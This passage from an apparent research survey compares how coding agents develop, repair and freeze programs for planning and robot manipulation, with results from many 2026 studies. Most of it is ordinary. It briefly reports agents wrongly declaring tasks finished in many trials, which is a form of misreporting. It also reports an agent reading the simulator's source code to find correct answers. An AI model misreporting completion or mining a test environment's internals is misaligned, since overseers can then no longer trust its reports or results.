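The two loops run at very different speeds. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (Talwar, Nijs and colleagues, 2026), a fairly small open model controlled a real robot arm. Loops that needed quick reactions, such as lowering the gripper until it touched something, ran inside the arm's control software because waiting for the model at every step would have taken too long. The model wrote and changed scripts between these movements. When the agent resumed successful sessions and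 repeated the tasks with the objects moved, it took about half as long, presumably because it could reuse its own scripts and measurements.

In *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), agents develop programs by experimenting on a real two-armed robot, and one case shows what each loop can fix. A program for unfolding a towel closed the left gripper on empty air, retried six times and stopped. The sensor loop detected every missed grasp, but the program's stored table height was 25 to 35 mm too high, so the fingers never reached the cloth. The agent then compared the stored height with readings from the wrist camera and changed the program to measure the table locally. On the next run, the gripper caught the towel on its first descent. This is a single recorded recovery, but it is typical in that a repair can change assumptions that retries inside the program keep.

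A *frozen program*, which the model no longer revises, can therefore still react to its surroundings and lacks only the repair loop.

### How much the feedback reveals

Take the invented mistake from the Spanner domain, where Bob picks up at most one spanner at each location. Suppose the program fails on a task with two nuts and both spanners at location1. The model could receive any of the following, roughly in order of how much information they contain:

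| Feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Failed |
| Score | Solved 5 of 6 tasks |
| Error message | No usable spanner for nut2 |
| State where it failed | Bob is at the gate with no usable spanner, nut2 is loose, and a spanner is still at location1 |
| Counterexample | That state, plus the full task that led to it |
| Full trace | Every action and state, including Bob leaving location1 after one pickup (on a robot, often with images) |
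| Answers to the model's own tests | With three spanners in one place, Bob picks up one |

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information. A score on 99 tasks has 100 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and many different mistakes could produce the same score. The state where the program failed is much more specific. For example, it may show that a spanner is still at location1, and the model can then look for the reason.

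More information doesn't always help, though. In CaP-X, raw camera images made results worse than text alone.

### Counterexamples for a heuristic

Pereira and colleagues use counterexamples to repair heuristics in a loop. They call the approach *property-guided synthesis* because it checks whether a heuristic has a precisely defined property instead of counting how many tasks it solves.

The property concerns *hill climbing*, a very simple search that always moves to a next state with a lower heuristic value and never backs up. It fails if it reaches a state with no lower neighbour. To define when this cannot happen, call a state *alive* if it is reachable from the start and not a goal, but a goal is still reachable from it. A step is *improving* if it lowers the heuristic value h. A heuristic is **direct** if, for every alive state s that improving steps can reach from the start,

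- at least one next state s′ has h(s′) < h(s), and
- every such s′ is either a goal or alive.

Hill climbing with a direct heuristic always reaches a goal. The heuristic value falls at every step, so the search never visits a state twice. Since there are finitely many states, the search must eventually stop, and it can only stop at a goal.

The simple sum suggested earlier for Spanner is not direct, because walking on from location1 without spanner2 lowers the sum even though it makes the task impossible. The heuristic from *LeanPlan*, which marks that state as a dead end, is direct on Bob's task. Its value falls from 7 to 0 in single steps, and no wrong move available to hill climbing lowers it.

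To test a heuristic, a program follows every improving step from the start of a training task. If it finds a state that isn't a goal and has no improving step, it stops and returns a counterexample containing the state, its value, and the value of every next state. In one Blocksworld example, the robot arm was holding block b3 while b1 and b2 stood on the table. The heuristic gave this state a value of 3, but putting b3 down led to a value of 4 and stacking it on b2 led to 6. For a dead end where no action is possible, the counterexample also includes the value of the previous state and a suggested value for the dead end, high enough to keep the search from entering it.

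The model receives this together with the domain, the failed task, and all its earlier heuristics with their counterexamples. The first four heuristics in the Blocksworld example passed 5, 16, 17 and 73 of the 99 training tasks before failing.

Another Blocksworld case shows why the values are useful. Block b1 is on b2, b3 is on b4, and the goal is to swap b1 and b3. The first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gives 4. Once the arm lifted either block, the heuristic added a penalty because the block's destination was covered. This raised the value to 5, so both possible moves looked bad. The final heuristic detects that the two blocks are in each other's way before either is lifted and starts at 6, so lifting one lowers the value to 5. Six is also the number of actions needed, because one block has to go on the table first.

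Pereira and colleagues compared this loop with the older method of writing 25 heuristics independently and keeping the best. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same ten domains.

| | Repair with counterexamples | 25 independent heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics written per run | 3.4 on average | 25 |
| Evaluation per domain | 10.75 minutes | 206 CPU-hours |
| Test tasks solved, hill climbing | 623 of 900 | 430 of 900 |
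| Test tasks solved, greedy best-first search | not reported | 573 of 900 |

The 206 hours come from the original study of the older method, so the ratio of 1,150 is only approximate. Most of the saving comes from stopping at the first counterexample rather than running a full search on every task with every candidate. Sokoban and Floortile needed the most repairs, with averages of 9 and 8 heuristics per run.

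Writing 25 independent heuristics also gives the model repeated attempts, but without feedback, so extra attempts can't explain the better result. The contribution of the counterexamples is less clear. Pereira and colleagues also ran the loop with weaker feedback, which identified an unsolved task and gave the number of states the search had explored. Those heuristics solved 573 tasks with greedy best-first search but only 412 with hill climbing. However, in that version they also gave the model a different goal, solving more tasks, and never mentioned directness. Giving the model the definition of a direct heuristic but no counterexamples would separate the effect of the goal from that of the counterexamples.

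Passing the test also doesn't prove that a heuristic is direct, even on the training tasks. A task can have exponentially many improving paths, so the test stops after 30 seconds, and a timeout without a counterexample counts as a pass. On the test tasks, hill climbing got stuck once in 2,700 runs, but about 830 runs reached the five-minute limit and might have got stuck later. In Sokoban, it never got stuck but solved only 30 of the 90 tasks in time. A heuristic that always keeps hill climbing from getting stuck in Sokoban probably has to be slow on some puzzles, because the domain is PSPACE-complete.

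### Outcomes, numbers and video

A robot has no equally simple property to check, and its failures are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues tested how much different records of a run help with four simulated tasks, including stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place. For each task and type of record, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program and revised it five times using two practice layouts. The final program ran 18 times on six new layouts. The basic record showed only whether the run succeeded, why it ended, how many actions the robot took and how long it took.

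| Added to the basic report | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.3% |
| Camera images from six moments | 47.2% |
| Full video | 50.0% |
| Full video and joint positions | 54.2% |
| Full video, joint positions and a tool for finding images | 33.3% |
| Numerical states of the robot and objects | 45.8% |
| Numerical states, progress events and images | 55.6% |
| All of these except the tool | 56.9% |

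Every richer report did better than the basic one. Extra attempts can't explain this, because each version had five revisions, and the runs with video and joint positions used only slightly more tokens than those with the basic report. The order among the richer reports means little, because each combination of task and feedback had just one development session, and a lucky or unlucky final program affects all 18 of its test runs. The benefit also varied by task. Numerical states raised success from 1 in 18 to 13 in 18 on pushing the T, but only from 7 in 18 to 8 in 18 on depositing a coin.

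The numerical states included exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have. On the real robot, the numbers could also be misleading. After a move in tic-tac-toe, the program reported that a ring was 80.6 mm from its target. The agent opened the image and saw five rings where the program had detected four, because it had merged two touching rings into one shape. With the detector fixed, the same image gave an error of 5.7 mm, which showed that the robot's movement had been fine.

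### How to organize the report

Feedback can contain the right facts in a form the model can't easily use. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 two rounds of feedback on five simulated tasks. They varied whether the feedback described the whole attempt, each robot motion, or each *skill*, a meaningful step such as locating or grasping an object.

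| Report covers | All five tasks | Hanging a tool | Packing syringes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempt | 25% | 7% | 90% |
| Each motion | 36% | 45% | 55% |
| Each skill | 52% | 90% | 50% |

When hanging a wrench, the robot missed at the end because it had misjudged the position of the wrench's ring much earlier. With one report per attempt, the agent kept changing the final reach. Reports on each motion didn't show the error because they left out perception, while reports on each skill included the misjudged position. For syringe packing, one report per attempt worked better, perhaps because a syringe lying across the opening already shows what went wrong.

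The same researchers varied how reports described positions. Average success was 19% when the report gave only the outcome, 30% with positions in the room's coordinates and 40% with positions relative to the objects. Adding labels for important parts, such as the ring of the wrench, raised it to 52%. The room coordinates already contained everything needed to calculate the relative positions:

position relative to object = Rᵀ × (gripper position − object position)

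where R describes how the object is turned. Suppose the gripper is 2 cm east and 1 cm north of a wrench's centre, and the wrench points north. The gripper is then 1 cm along the wrench and 2 cm to one side of it, which explains a missed grasp at once. The model could have done this calculation itself, but often didn't do it reliably.

Models also differ in how well they use the same feedback. In a version of the study with expert-written skills, Claude Opus 5 at a high effort setting rose from 45% to 74% after two rounds of feedback, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 43% to 48%. Writing a good first program and repairing a faulty one seem to be partly separate abilities.

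### Programs that investigate a failure

A program's trace sometimes lacks the information needed to explain a failure. For example, if a flying robot drops a tool while its camera points elsewhere, the trace won't show where the tool landed. *Fly-by-Code* (Lee, Seo et al., 2026) lets an agent write a separate diagnostic program after each attempt. This program can fly the camera to a better viewpoint or test a physical explanation for the failure. It runs in simulation after the system has recorded the attempt's result, and the scene resets before the next attempt.

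In one task, an agent had to use a flying robot with an arm to carry bottles in baskets, without knowing the robot's weight limit. The agent's diagnostic program tried to lift a 1.2 kg load, but the robot rejected the command. The next program regrouped the bottles into loads of at most 1.1 kg and succeeded. In another task, pushing a carton kept turning it. The agent tried six different pushes, measured each rotation and used the results to choose where to push.

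Across six simulated tasks with ten trials each, Claude Opus 5 produced these results:

| Feedback | Success | Wrongly declared finished |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output and final images | 31.7% | 25 of 60 trials |
| Also a record of each call, with images | 48.3% | 19 of 60 trials |
| Diagnostic programs | 75.0% | 5 of 60 trials |

Much of the improvement came from stopping at the right time. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished gives up its remaining repairs.

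All three versions allowed one initial program and ten revisions, but the diagnostic runs didn't count towards this limit, so the diagnostic version had more simulator time and more model calls. Lee and colleagues also tried giving agents all the raw video and logs to inspect freely. On the task of fetching a bottle from a cabinet, this produced at most half the success rate of the diagnostic programs, so access to more recordings wasn't enough. This comparison doesn't show what the other versions could have done with the same extra simulator time.

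### Traces, saved repairs and resets

*ASPIRE* combines detailed traces with a library of past repairs. It stores the inputs, result and any error for every call to a perception, planning or movement function, along with images from just before and after the call. In one household task, a robot found a radio on a table but never reached it. The trace showed that perception had worked and that the navigation function kept returning planning errors. The program was choosing destinations within about 20 cm of the table, where the planner's collision check rejected them. The agent rewrote the program to try several directions of approach, and the robot picked up the radio.

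The system then saved the repair as advice for other tasks with similar errors. A repair enters the library only after a fresh agent reproduces its success on the original task.

Li and colleagues report that ASPIRE's average success on LIBERO-PRO rose from 14% to 62% when they added the traces and the library. They added both at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The software that records the traces also reruns candidate repairs, so the 48-point gain could come from better diagnosis, advice from other tasks or more attempts.

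Being able to reset the scene may help a coding agent more than knowing exactly where objects are. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on a wide range of simulated robots. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks when it could read the simulator's full state and reset the scene without limit, but 30% of the same tasks with only the robot's sensors and normally no resets. When the researchers provided these advantages separately, resets helped more than exact object positions. For steps that needed precision, resets helped, but exact positions alone did not.

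A repair loop has to compare two programs from the same starting point, which a reset allows. A reset also lets an agent keep trying until something works once. In most tasks with full access, the agent submitted a recorded movement, which a separate program replayed from the same fixed start. The 77% is therefore weak evidence that a solution would still work if the objects moved.

### Trying again without feedback

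Repeated attempts can raise success a great deal even when the model learns nothing from them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's first program succeeded 19.3% of the time on 700 simulated scenes. The formula predicts 72% after six attempts, and the model reached 73.1% without feedback and 89.6% with it. About 54 of the 70 percentage points between a single attempt and the full repair loop came from trying again, so comparing only those two would overstate the effect of feedback.

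Any claim that feedback helps needs a control group that gets no feedback but has the same number of extra attempts and, ideally, the same number of tokens. Even an improvement over this control doesn't show that the model used the information about its failure, because the feedback might contain general advice that would have helped anyway.

Aphale and Singh tested this on 252 failed programs for lifting or stacking cubes. Software assigned each failure one of 14 labels and looked up fixed advice for it, such as grasping the object at its centre. The simulator reset the scene, and the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one. It could retry up to five times.

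| Feedback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Advice for the actual failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different failure on the same kind of task | 86.1% |
| The same advice every time | 86.1% |

Advice for the wrong failure helped about as much as advice for the right one, though the true difference could be about five or six points either way. The advice apparently worked mainly by reminding the model how to do the task. Giving it from the start, along with the longer instructions normally used for retries, raised first-attempt success on the 700 scenes from 19.3% to 36.9%. Success after six attempts was 92.4%, about the same as with feedback.

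The advice could also do harm. One task required the robot to pick up a nut by its rim, but the advice for a failed grasp was to aim for the centre. With this advice, the model recovered from 82.5% of failures, compared with 97.5% when it simply tried again.

Showing the model its failed program and asking for an edit worked much worse, with a recovery rate of 21.4%. The instructions also changed, so the old code may not fully explain the lower rate. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary programming problems. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did better starting afresh than repairing their code, which the study attributes to *anchoring*, where the next attempt stays close to the failed one. Detailed feedback had no detectable benefit over just telling the model its attempt was wrong.

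These results come from small models, and Aphale and Singh's 14 labels are much cruder than a video or a list of heuristic values. They also tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but it recovered from 52 of 55 stacking failures both with and without feedback, so feedback had little room to help. A stronger model may well make better use of a detailed trace. One could test this by giving it the trace of a different failure on the same task, with the same number of runs and tokens, and checking whether its repairs are worse than with the correct trace.

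## Writing the program in advance, rewriting it, or acting without one

A model can finish all its repairs before a task begins and leave behind a frozen program. It can also keep rewriting its code while the task is under way, or write no overall program and decide on every action itself. The usual case for writing the program first combines five claims:

- A finished program costs almost nothing to run again.
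- A computer does arithmetic and follows loops and branches exactly.
- People can read the program before it runs.
- The same program can handle larger tasks than the ones the model practised on.
- Later programs can reuse its parts.

Exact arithmetic is a reason to write code, but an agent that chooses every action can also write code for single calculations. Rerunning a finished program takes few resources, which is a reason to write the whole program in advance, but only if the task comes up again.

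### Writing out the whole plan

The claim about larger tasks used to be easy to defend, because a model that writes a plan action by action can make a mistake at any step. If each action is right with probability q, independently of the others, a plan of L actions is valid with probability qᴸ. For 200 actions, this is 13% if q = 99% and 82% if q = 99.9%.

Recent models evidently make very few such mistakes. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The researchers have since updated the study with newer models. They gave each model a PDDL domain and task, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common errors. The models had no tools, and VAL checked their plans. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with Scorpion Maidu, the best of three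 conventional planners, which had 30 minutes per task. For the last column, the researchers replaced every name in the PDDL with a random string.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
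| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. One of GPT-5's valid plans, for Miconic, had 1,729 steps.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. It never recognised the other four domains, yet with random names it solved only seven fewer tasks across those four. Names chosen to confuse a model can do more harm than random ones. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports steep drops in performance for two open models, especially in Blocksworld. In one test, asking o4-mini to translate the names back into meaningful ones raised its success rate from 60% to 98%.

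Writing one program for the whole domain doesn't obviously solve more tasks than writing a plan for each task. In one study, plans that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote directly solved 68% of tasks. In Pereira and colleagues' experiment, hill climbing with heuristics written by the same model solved 69%. Both approaches solved a third of the Sokoban tasks. The two studies used different tasks and slightly different domains, so these results are only roughly comparable.

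The difference in computation is much clearer. Gemini sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single task, while Pereira and colleagues' loop needed an average of 3.4 heuristics for an entire domain. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that direct planning takes orders of magnitude more energy than a conventional planner. In Blocksworld, Gemini often follows the same generalized plan as DeepSeek's program, putting every block on the table and then building the towers, but it uses reasoning tokens on every step.

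Handing the problem to a planner helps some models more than others. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares direct planning with a system that writes PDDL and calls a planner. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of the tasks either way, while GPT-5-mini improved from 76.6% to 91.6% with the planner.

### Choosing one movement at a time

A robot can rarely follow a plan written out in full, because nobody knows in advance whether a grasp will hold. Without a program, the model can look at the camera images, command one movement and look again. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) studied GPT-6 Astra doing this on 12 robot benchmarks. With every command, the model had to state its immediate aim, such as closing the gripper on an eraser. GPT-6 Astra also judged from the images whether each movement had achieved its aim. Its verdicts agreed closely with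 human labels on a sample of 400 movements.

In about half of the successful episodes, the model corrected at least one failed movement. It recovered from 57.7% of its failures overall. Grasping was the most common problem, while acting on the wrong object accounted for at most 0.2% of failures. Episodes with one or two failed movements succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for episodes without any.

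A language model that chooses every movement itself already competes with policies trained on demonstrations (neural networks that imitate recordings of people operating a robot). Li and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, working this way, succeeded 22.5% of the time on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 robot tasks, compared with 19.3% for the best of 40 trained policies.

A program can retry a missed grasp too, but only if its programmer anticipated that failure. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that this is a serious limit. After a failed insertion, a robot may need a closer view, a new estimate of the alignment or a different direction of approach, and it's hard to write a rule in advance for choosing among them. Their agent controls real robot arms throughout the task, writing small programs to measure positions and calculate movements. With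 GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight set-ups. It turned six dice to a requested number in 10 of 10 trials and hit a target with a thrown object in 9 of 10. The exception was folding a towel with both arms moving at once, which succeeded in 3 of 5 trials.

The agent was slow and expensive. Successful trials averaged 38 minutes and $21 for the dice, and 11 minutes and $8 for the throw. A faster version submits several measurements and movements together, and the robot stops if a result differs from what the agent expected. This more than halved the average time on all five tasks tested, cut the cost by over 60%, and succeeded in 24 of 25 trials. A batch of steps with stopping conditions is a small program, so the agent became faster by partly returning to writing programs.

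Other results also suggest that code helps an agent that makes its own decisions. Li and colleagues report that an agent in *PyRUA-Lean* that acted through pieces of code succeeded on 71.7% of 700 simulated tasks, while one that made single tool calls succeeded on 63.1% and cost more than twice as much. Another system, Auriga, solved all 30 cases, but only 19 when its developers removed its ability to run programs. ALRM found the opposite for most large models. But its functions returned made-up positions, and language models graded the sequences of actions, so its results are weak evidence of whether a robot would have succeeded.

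### Rewriting code during the task

In *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu et al., 2026), GPT-5.5 writes a control function for a simulated arm. At every step, the function reads the state of the robot and the objects and returns a target for each joint. After every 50 steps, the model receives new camera images and its previous code, and writes a new function. An episode lasts 500 steps, so the model writes about ten functions. In the comparison condition, it writes one function that runs for all 500 steps.

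With rewriting, the arm completed 20 of 57 household tasks (35.1%), compared with 2 of 57 (3.5%) without it. Both versions could react to sensor readings, so the gain came from rewriting. For example, if one function closed the gripper beside a bottle and lifted nothing, the next could try again with a corrected position. The model recovered from 27.3% of failed grasps this way.

The overall difference is too large to be due to chance, since every task ran once under each condition. The evidence is weaker within the three groups of scenes. The formula that Naouali and colleagues name gives confidence intervals that overlap in two of the three groups, although they write that the intervals don't overlap in any.

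It is less clear what the 3.5% implies about programs in general. The model got one call instead of ten, and the worked examples in its prompt each covered a single phase of a movement, which suits short functions better than a program for the whole task. It also had no practice run, so it couldn't find even simple mistakes. Rewriting also takes time. A new function took a median of 18.8 seconds, so an episode includes about three minutes of waiting.

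Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, divide the work differently. In their system, URAI, a coding agent writes tools in advance, each of which carries out a complete motion. One tool, for example, approaches an object, grasps it, carries it, puts it down and moves away. A second agent chooses a tool, looks at the result and chooses the next. In one comparison, this agent instead had to write a program over the same tools and let it run without further decisions. These are the combined results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5:

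| Task | Program written in advance | Decision after each tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Swap blocks | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Stack blocks | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Pour balls into a vase | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Fold clothes | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 24% | 56% |

Half of the gap comes from swapping blocks. Without that task, the totals are 28% and 48%, still a sizeable difference, though it could partly be chance. The programs didn't reliably save time or tokens either. With Opus, an episode took 15.1 minutes and 38,000 output tokens when the model wrote a program, and 13.4 minutes and 20,000 tokens when it decided what to do after each call. The models seem to have written a new program for each episode, which gives up the main advantage of having one.

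Across four models, success rose from 18% when the models commanded individual fingertip positions to 53% when they used the tools. So code worked well for the motions, but the model was better at deciding what to do next.

### Developing a program and freezing it

VLCP and URAI provide little evidence about programs that a model has tested on many practice tasks. Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such programs in 28 simulated environments in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*. In task and motion planning, what to do next depends on the geometry. For instance, a robot may have to work out which obstacles to move before it can reach a block. A coding agent got a description of the task, access to the simulator and $20 worth of model use. It then had to submit one program, which ran on 100 new tasks without any model. The researchers repeated this five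 times per environment.

For 16 of the environments, there were also planners with descriptions, skills and sampling methods written by experts:

| Method | Average success | Computing time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built planners | 47% | 29 seconds |
| Programs by GPT-5.6-Sol | 56% | not reported |
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 2.1 seconds |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 0.5 seconds |

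The times cover the 14 of these environments in which the number of objects varies. Every method had 60 seconds per task, and the planners might have solved more with a longer limit. The planners start each task from scratch, while the programs can build in whatever the agent learned during practice. In one environment, the simulator reported the positions of objects but not of the robot's hand. Opus had the robot hold a cube, moved the arm, and used the cube's reported positions to correct its model of the arm. This reduced the average error from 38.9 mm to 1.8 mm.

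On average, the programs continued to outperform the planners as the number of objects grew, but some programs failed with more objects. When sorting cubes into bins, GPT-6 Astra's programs chose each cube's bin based on the cube's position in the simulator's list. This rule worked for four cubes but failed on every task with twenty. When the agent could read the simulator's source code, it found the correct bins there, and success rose from 43% to 95%.

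The quality of a frozen program also depends on luck. Opus's five programs for placing cubes on a shelf had success rates from 0% to 100%. Anyone relying on such a program should have the agent write several and compare them on new tasks.

*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea much further, keeping a collection of robot programs, each a folder of several files. In every round, a coding agent picks one, edits it and tries it in the simulator. The new version joins the collection if it scores better than the old one on a few practice tasks. The system keeps any program that is best at some task, even if it is poor at others, because a later edit may combine its strengths with something else.

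After 200 rounds costing $2,821, the best program averaged 70.0% on the seven CaP-Bench tasks. The strongest system in *CaP-X* had reached 68.3% with up to 66 model calls per trial, and 24% when it had to write one program without feedback. A single session with the Codex agent cost about $3 and produced a program that scored 30%. The frozen 70.0% program succeeded only once in 100 trials on the nut-assembly task, in which the robot has to fit a nut onto a peg. OpenRUA, with a newer model, force readings and an agent in control, later succeeded every time on this task.

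More practice can also improve the program. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAX, a system in which a coding agent practises for a fixed number of episodes and then submits a program. On RoboDojo, its program for plugging in a charger succeeded 26% of the time after four practice episodes and 94% after eight. For hanging mugs, the score stayed between 33% and 39% with 16, 32 or 64 episodes. Many of these results come from one session each, so they can be erratic. On one task for a robot hand, success was 100% after 8 episodes, 55% after 16 and 93% after 32. According to Li and colleagues, choosing the actions for one RoboDojo task took 17 minutes in the first successful episode and about 6 seconds per episode once the program was choosing them.

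On real robots, every practice run takes time and often needs a person to reset the scene. Li and colleagues describe ACE-CaP-0, in which Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs on two real arms with at most ten such resets per task. The programs were then frozen and succeeded in 221 of 240 trials over eight tasks. On one task, plugging in a charger, a program developed only in simulation never succeeded because it couldn't grasp the real plug. When the agent practised on the real robot and could also consult the simulation, its program succeeded every time. Each condition had a single development run, so the exact rates could easily differ in another run.

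Development can also take much longer. In *PyRUA-REAL*, the time to a first success ranged from 1.5 hours for storing blocks to 45 hours for pushing a T-shaped object into place. After 240 hours, the agents still had no program that could plug in an Ethernet cable without a model's help. These are the costs side by side:

| Approach | Development | One run | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merler and colleagues, simulation | Up to $20 per program | 0.5 to 2.1 seconds of computing | 82% to 95% with the two best models |
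| RHO, simulation | $2,821 for seven tasks | No model calls to write code | 70% |
| ACE-CaP-0, real arms | Up to ten resets per task | 1 to 2.3 minutes | 92% |
| *PyRUA-REAL*, real arms | 1.5 to 45 hours, with one task unsolved | 3 to 17 minutes | Not comparable |
| Jia and colleagues, agent in control of real arms | Almost none | 11 to 51 minutes, $7 to $24 | At least 80% in seven of eight set-ups |

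### What a reader can learn from the code

People can examine a frozen program before the robot moves. RAX's program for opening a real air fryer's drawer, putting in a banana and closing the drawer is about 1,500 lines of Python. To find the fryer, it fits a circle to the dark points of the lid and accepts a radius between 4.5 and 8 cm. It also contains fixed heights and handle dimensions that the agent measured on its first attempt. A reader can tell from these numbers that the program probably won't work with a much larger fryer. Such a limit would be very hard to find in a neural network's weights.

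Few people will read 1,500 lines of code for every household task. Some programs also call neural networks to recognise objects, and those parts remain opaque. The code specifies which lid sizes the program accepts, but not which fryer the robot will encounter. An agent that chooses each movement can record its aims, as in AgentRoboCritic, but people can read them only during the task.

### Programs and trained policies

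Comparisons between programs and trained policies often favour programs, but the two sides rarely get the same help. The figures below come from Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues:

| Test | Programs | Best trained policy | Important differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven RoboDojo tasks | 78.3% | 24.9% | The agent had depth images, the scoring rules and a picture of the finished task |
| HumanoidArena, seven tasks for a humanoid robot | 89.8% | 81.9% | 3 demonstrations per task for the agent, 100 for the policy |
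| Original LIBERO tasks | 98.5% | 98.8% | The policy trained on 50 demonstrations per task |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects moved | 76.0% | 42.3% | The agent could practise on up to five layouts with moved objects |
| Pushing a T in a 2D simulator | 97.2% | 62.5% | The policy trained on 200 demonstrations |

The first four rows are RAX's results, and the last is for a program by Claude Fable 5.

Li and colleagues report that on BiGym 2.0, a set of simulated household tasks for a humanoid robot, programs written by coding agents did worse than a fine-tuned *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The programs still did better on average than policies trained by reinforcement learning from demonstrations. The original LIBERO tasks fit the same pattern, in which programs have little or no advantage when a policy has trained on demonstrations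 of very similar tasks.

The largest published gaps between programs and policies are partly due to a testing error. LIBERO-PRO includes tasks with a changed goal, on which well-known policies scored 0% to 1%. But the benchmark's code gave the policies the wrong instructions, because it took them from file names that still described the old goals. With the right instructions, the policy π0.5 scored 11% to 61%, depending on the group of tasks. RHO averaged 37% to 62% on such tasks, so programs probably still have an advantage, but a much smaller one.

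Unequal information may explain some of the remaining gaps, but how much is hard to tell. On RoboDojo, the scoring rules and a picture of the goal could help with any task, and depth images make it easier to measure positions. When the objects move, a few practice episodes with the new layouts are an obvious advantage that the policies didn't have. In a partial check on HumanoidArena, RAX's agent saw the three demonstrations without the recorded movements, and its programs averaged 81.9%, the same as the best policy. The agent still had depth images and up to 128 practice episodes per task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a program.

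The choice of tests also matters. The LIBERO-PRO comparisons in Li and colleagues' survey include moved objects and changed goals, where the policies do badly, but leave out altered objects and reworded instructions, where the policies mostly hold up. A program that relies on colour to find a mug might do worse than a policy on an altered mug.

Combining generated code with a trained policy can work better than using either alone. In a test with 60 episodes per method, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 40 by writing code, and a trained policy succeeded in 32. Code that left the grasping to the policy succeeded in 51.

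### Saving skills for later tasks

The last claimed advantage of programs is that new programs can reuse parts of old ones. Voyager, a 2023 system that played Minecraft, popularized this idea. Its model wrote small programs for skills, checked whether they worked, and stored the successful ones in a library so that new programs could call them.

VLCP borrowed the idea in a simpler form. It saves any helper function that loads without an error and shows the 12 newest to the model, without testing whether they are useful. RAX stores a skill only after the program has succeeded without supervision. After one of its robots had learned to wipe up soy sauce with a towel, the operator asked it to use paper towels instead. The new program called the old functions for finding the stain and wiping, and added code for pulling sheets from the box and throwing them away. It removed the stain in both real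 trials, but some paper stayed on the table until the agent cleaned it up under supervision.

How much a library helps depends on the model and the task. On long LIBERO-PRO tasks, ASPIRE's programs succeeded 30.5% of the time with a library from 90 other tasks and 4.7% with an empty one. But in *Embodied Skill Bench*, the strongest model did worse when it had to use stored skills. In a later RoboDojo study with GPT-6 Astra, a library that the model wrote itself gave no clear benefit. For strong models, the main gain may be time, since Jia and colleagues' agent finished repeated tasks faster when it could reuse saved procedures. A library can also preserve mistakes and spread them to new programs.

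### When each choice pays

How often the task repeats matters most for cost. Murray and colleagues' break-even rule for planning programs also works for robots if it allows for failed attempts. Suppose a program takes time D to develop and t per run, and succeeds with probability p, while an agent that stays in control takes time T per attempt and succeeds with probability P. If a failure does no harm and the robot can simply try again, the average times per success are t/p and T/P, and the break-even number of successful tasks is

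D / (T/P − t/p)

Suppose an agent always succeeds in 20 minutes, while a program takes 3 minutes per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. Each success with the program then saves an average of 20 − 3/0.9 ≈ 16.7 minutes. At that rate, the program makes up for 1.5 hours of development by the sixth task, and for 45 hours after about 160 tasks. These times are typical of the real-robot studies above, but no single study measured all of them on the same task. For a single planning task of moderate size, a strong model may as well write the plan directly.

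The formula assumes that future tasks resemble the practice tasks. In the example, the program stays faster than the agent until the program's success rate falls to 15%, because retries are quick. The program loses this advantage if a failure breaks a glass or knocks an object out of reach. When the scene is unpredictable and mistakes are hard to undo, an agent that checks each result is worth the extra minutes.

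The time a model takes to think can rule out controlling a robot directly, without a program. An arm on a table can usually hold still while a model thinks for 20 seconds, but a drone has to keep flying. Agents seem to take this into account when they can choose. In *Embodied First Exam*, agents controlled the robot directly in 61% of attempts when the simulation waited for them, but used a program in 97% of attempts when it kept running.

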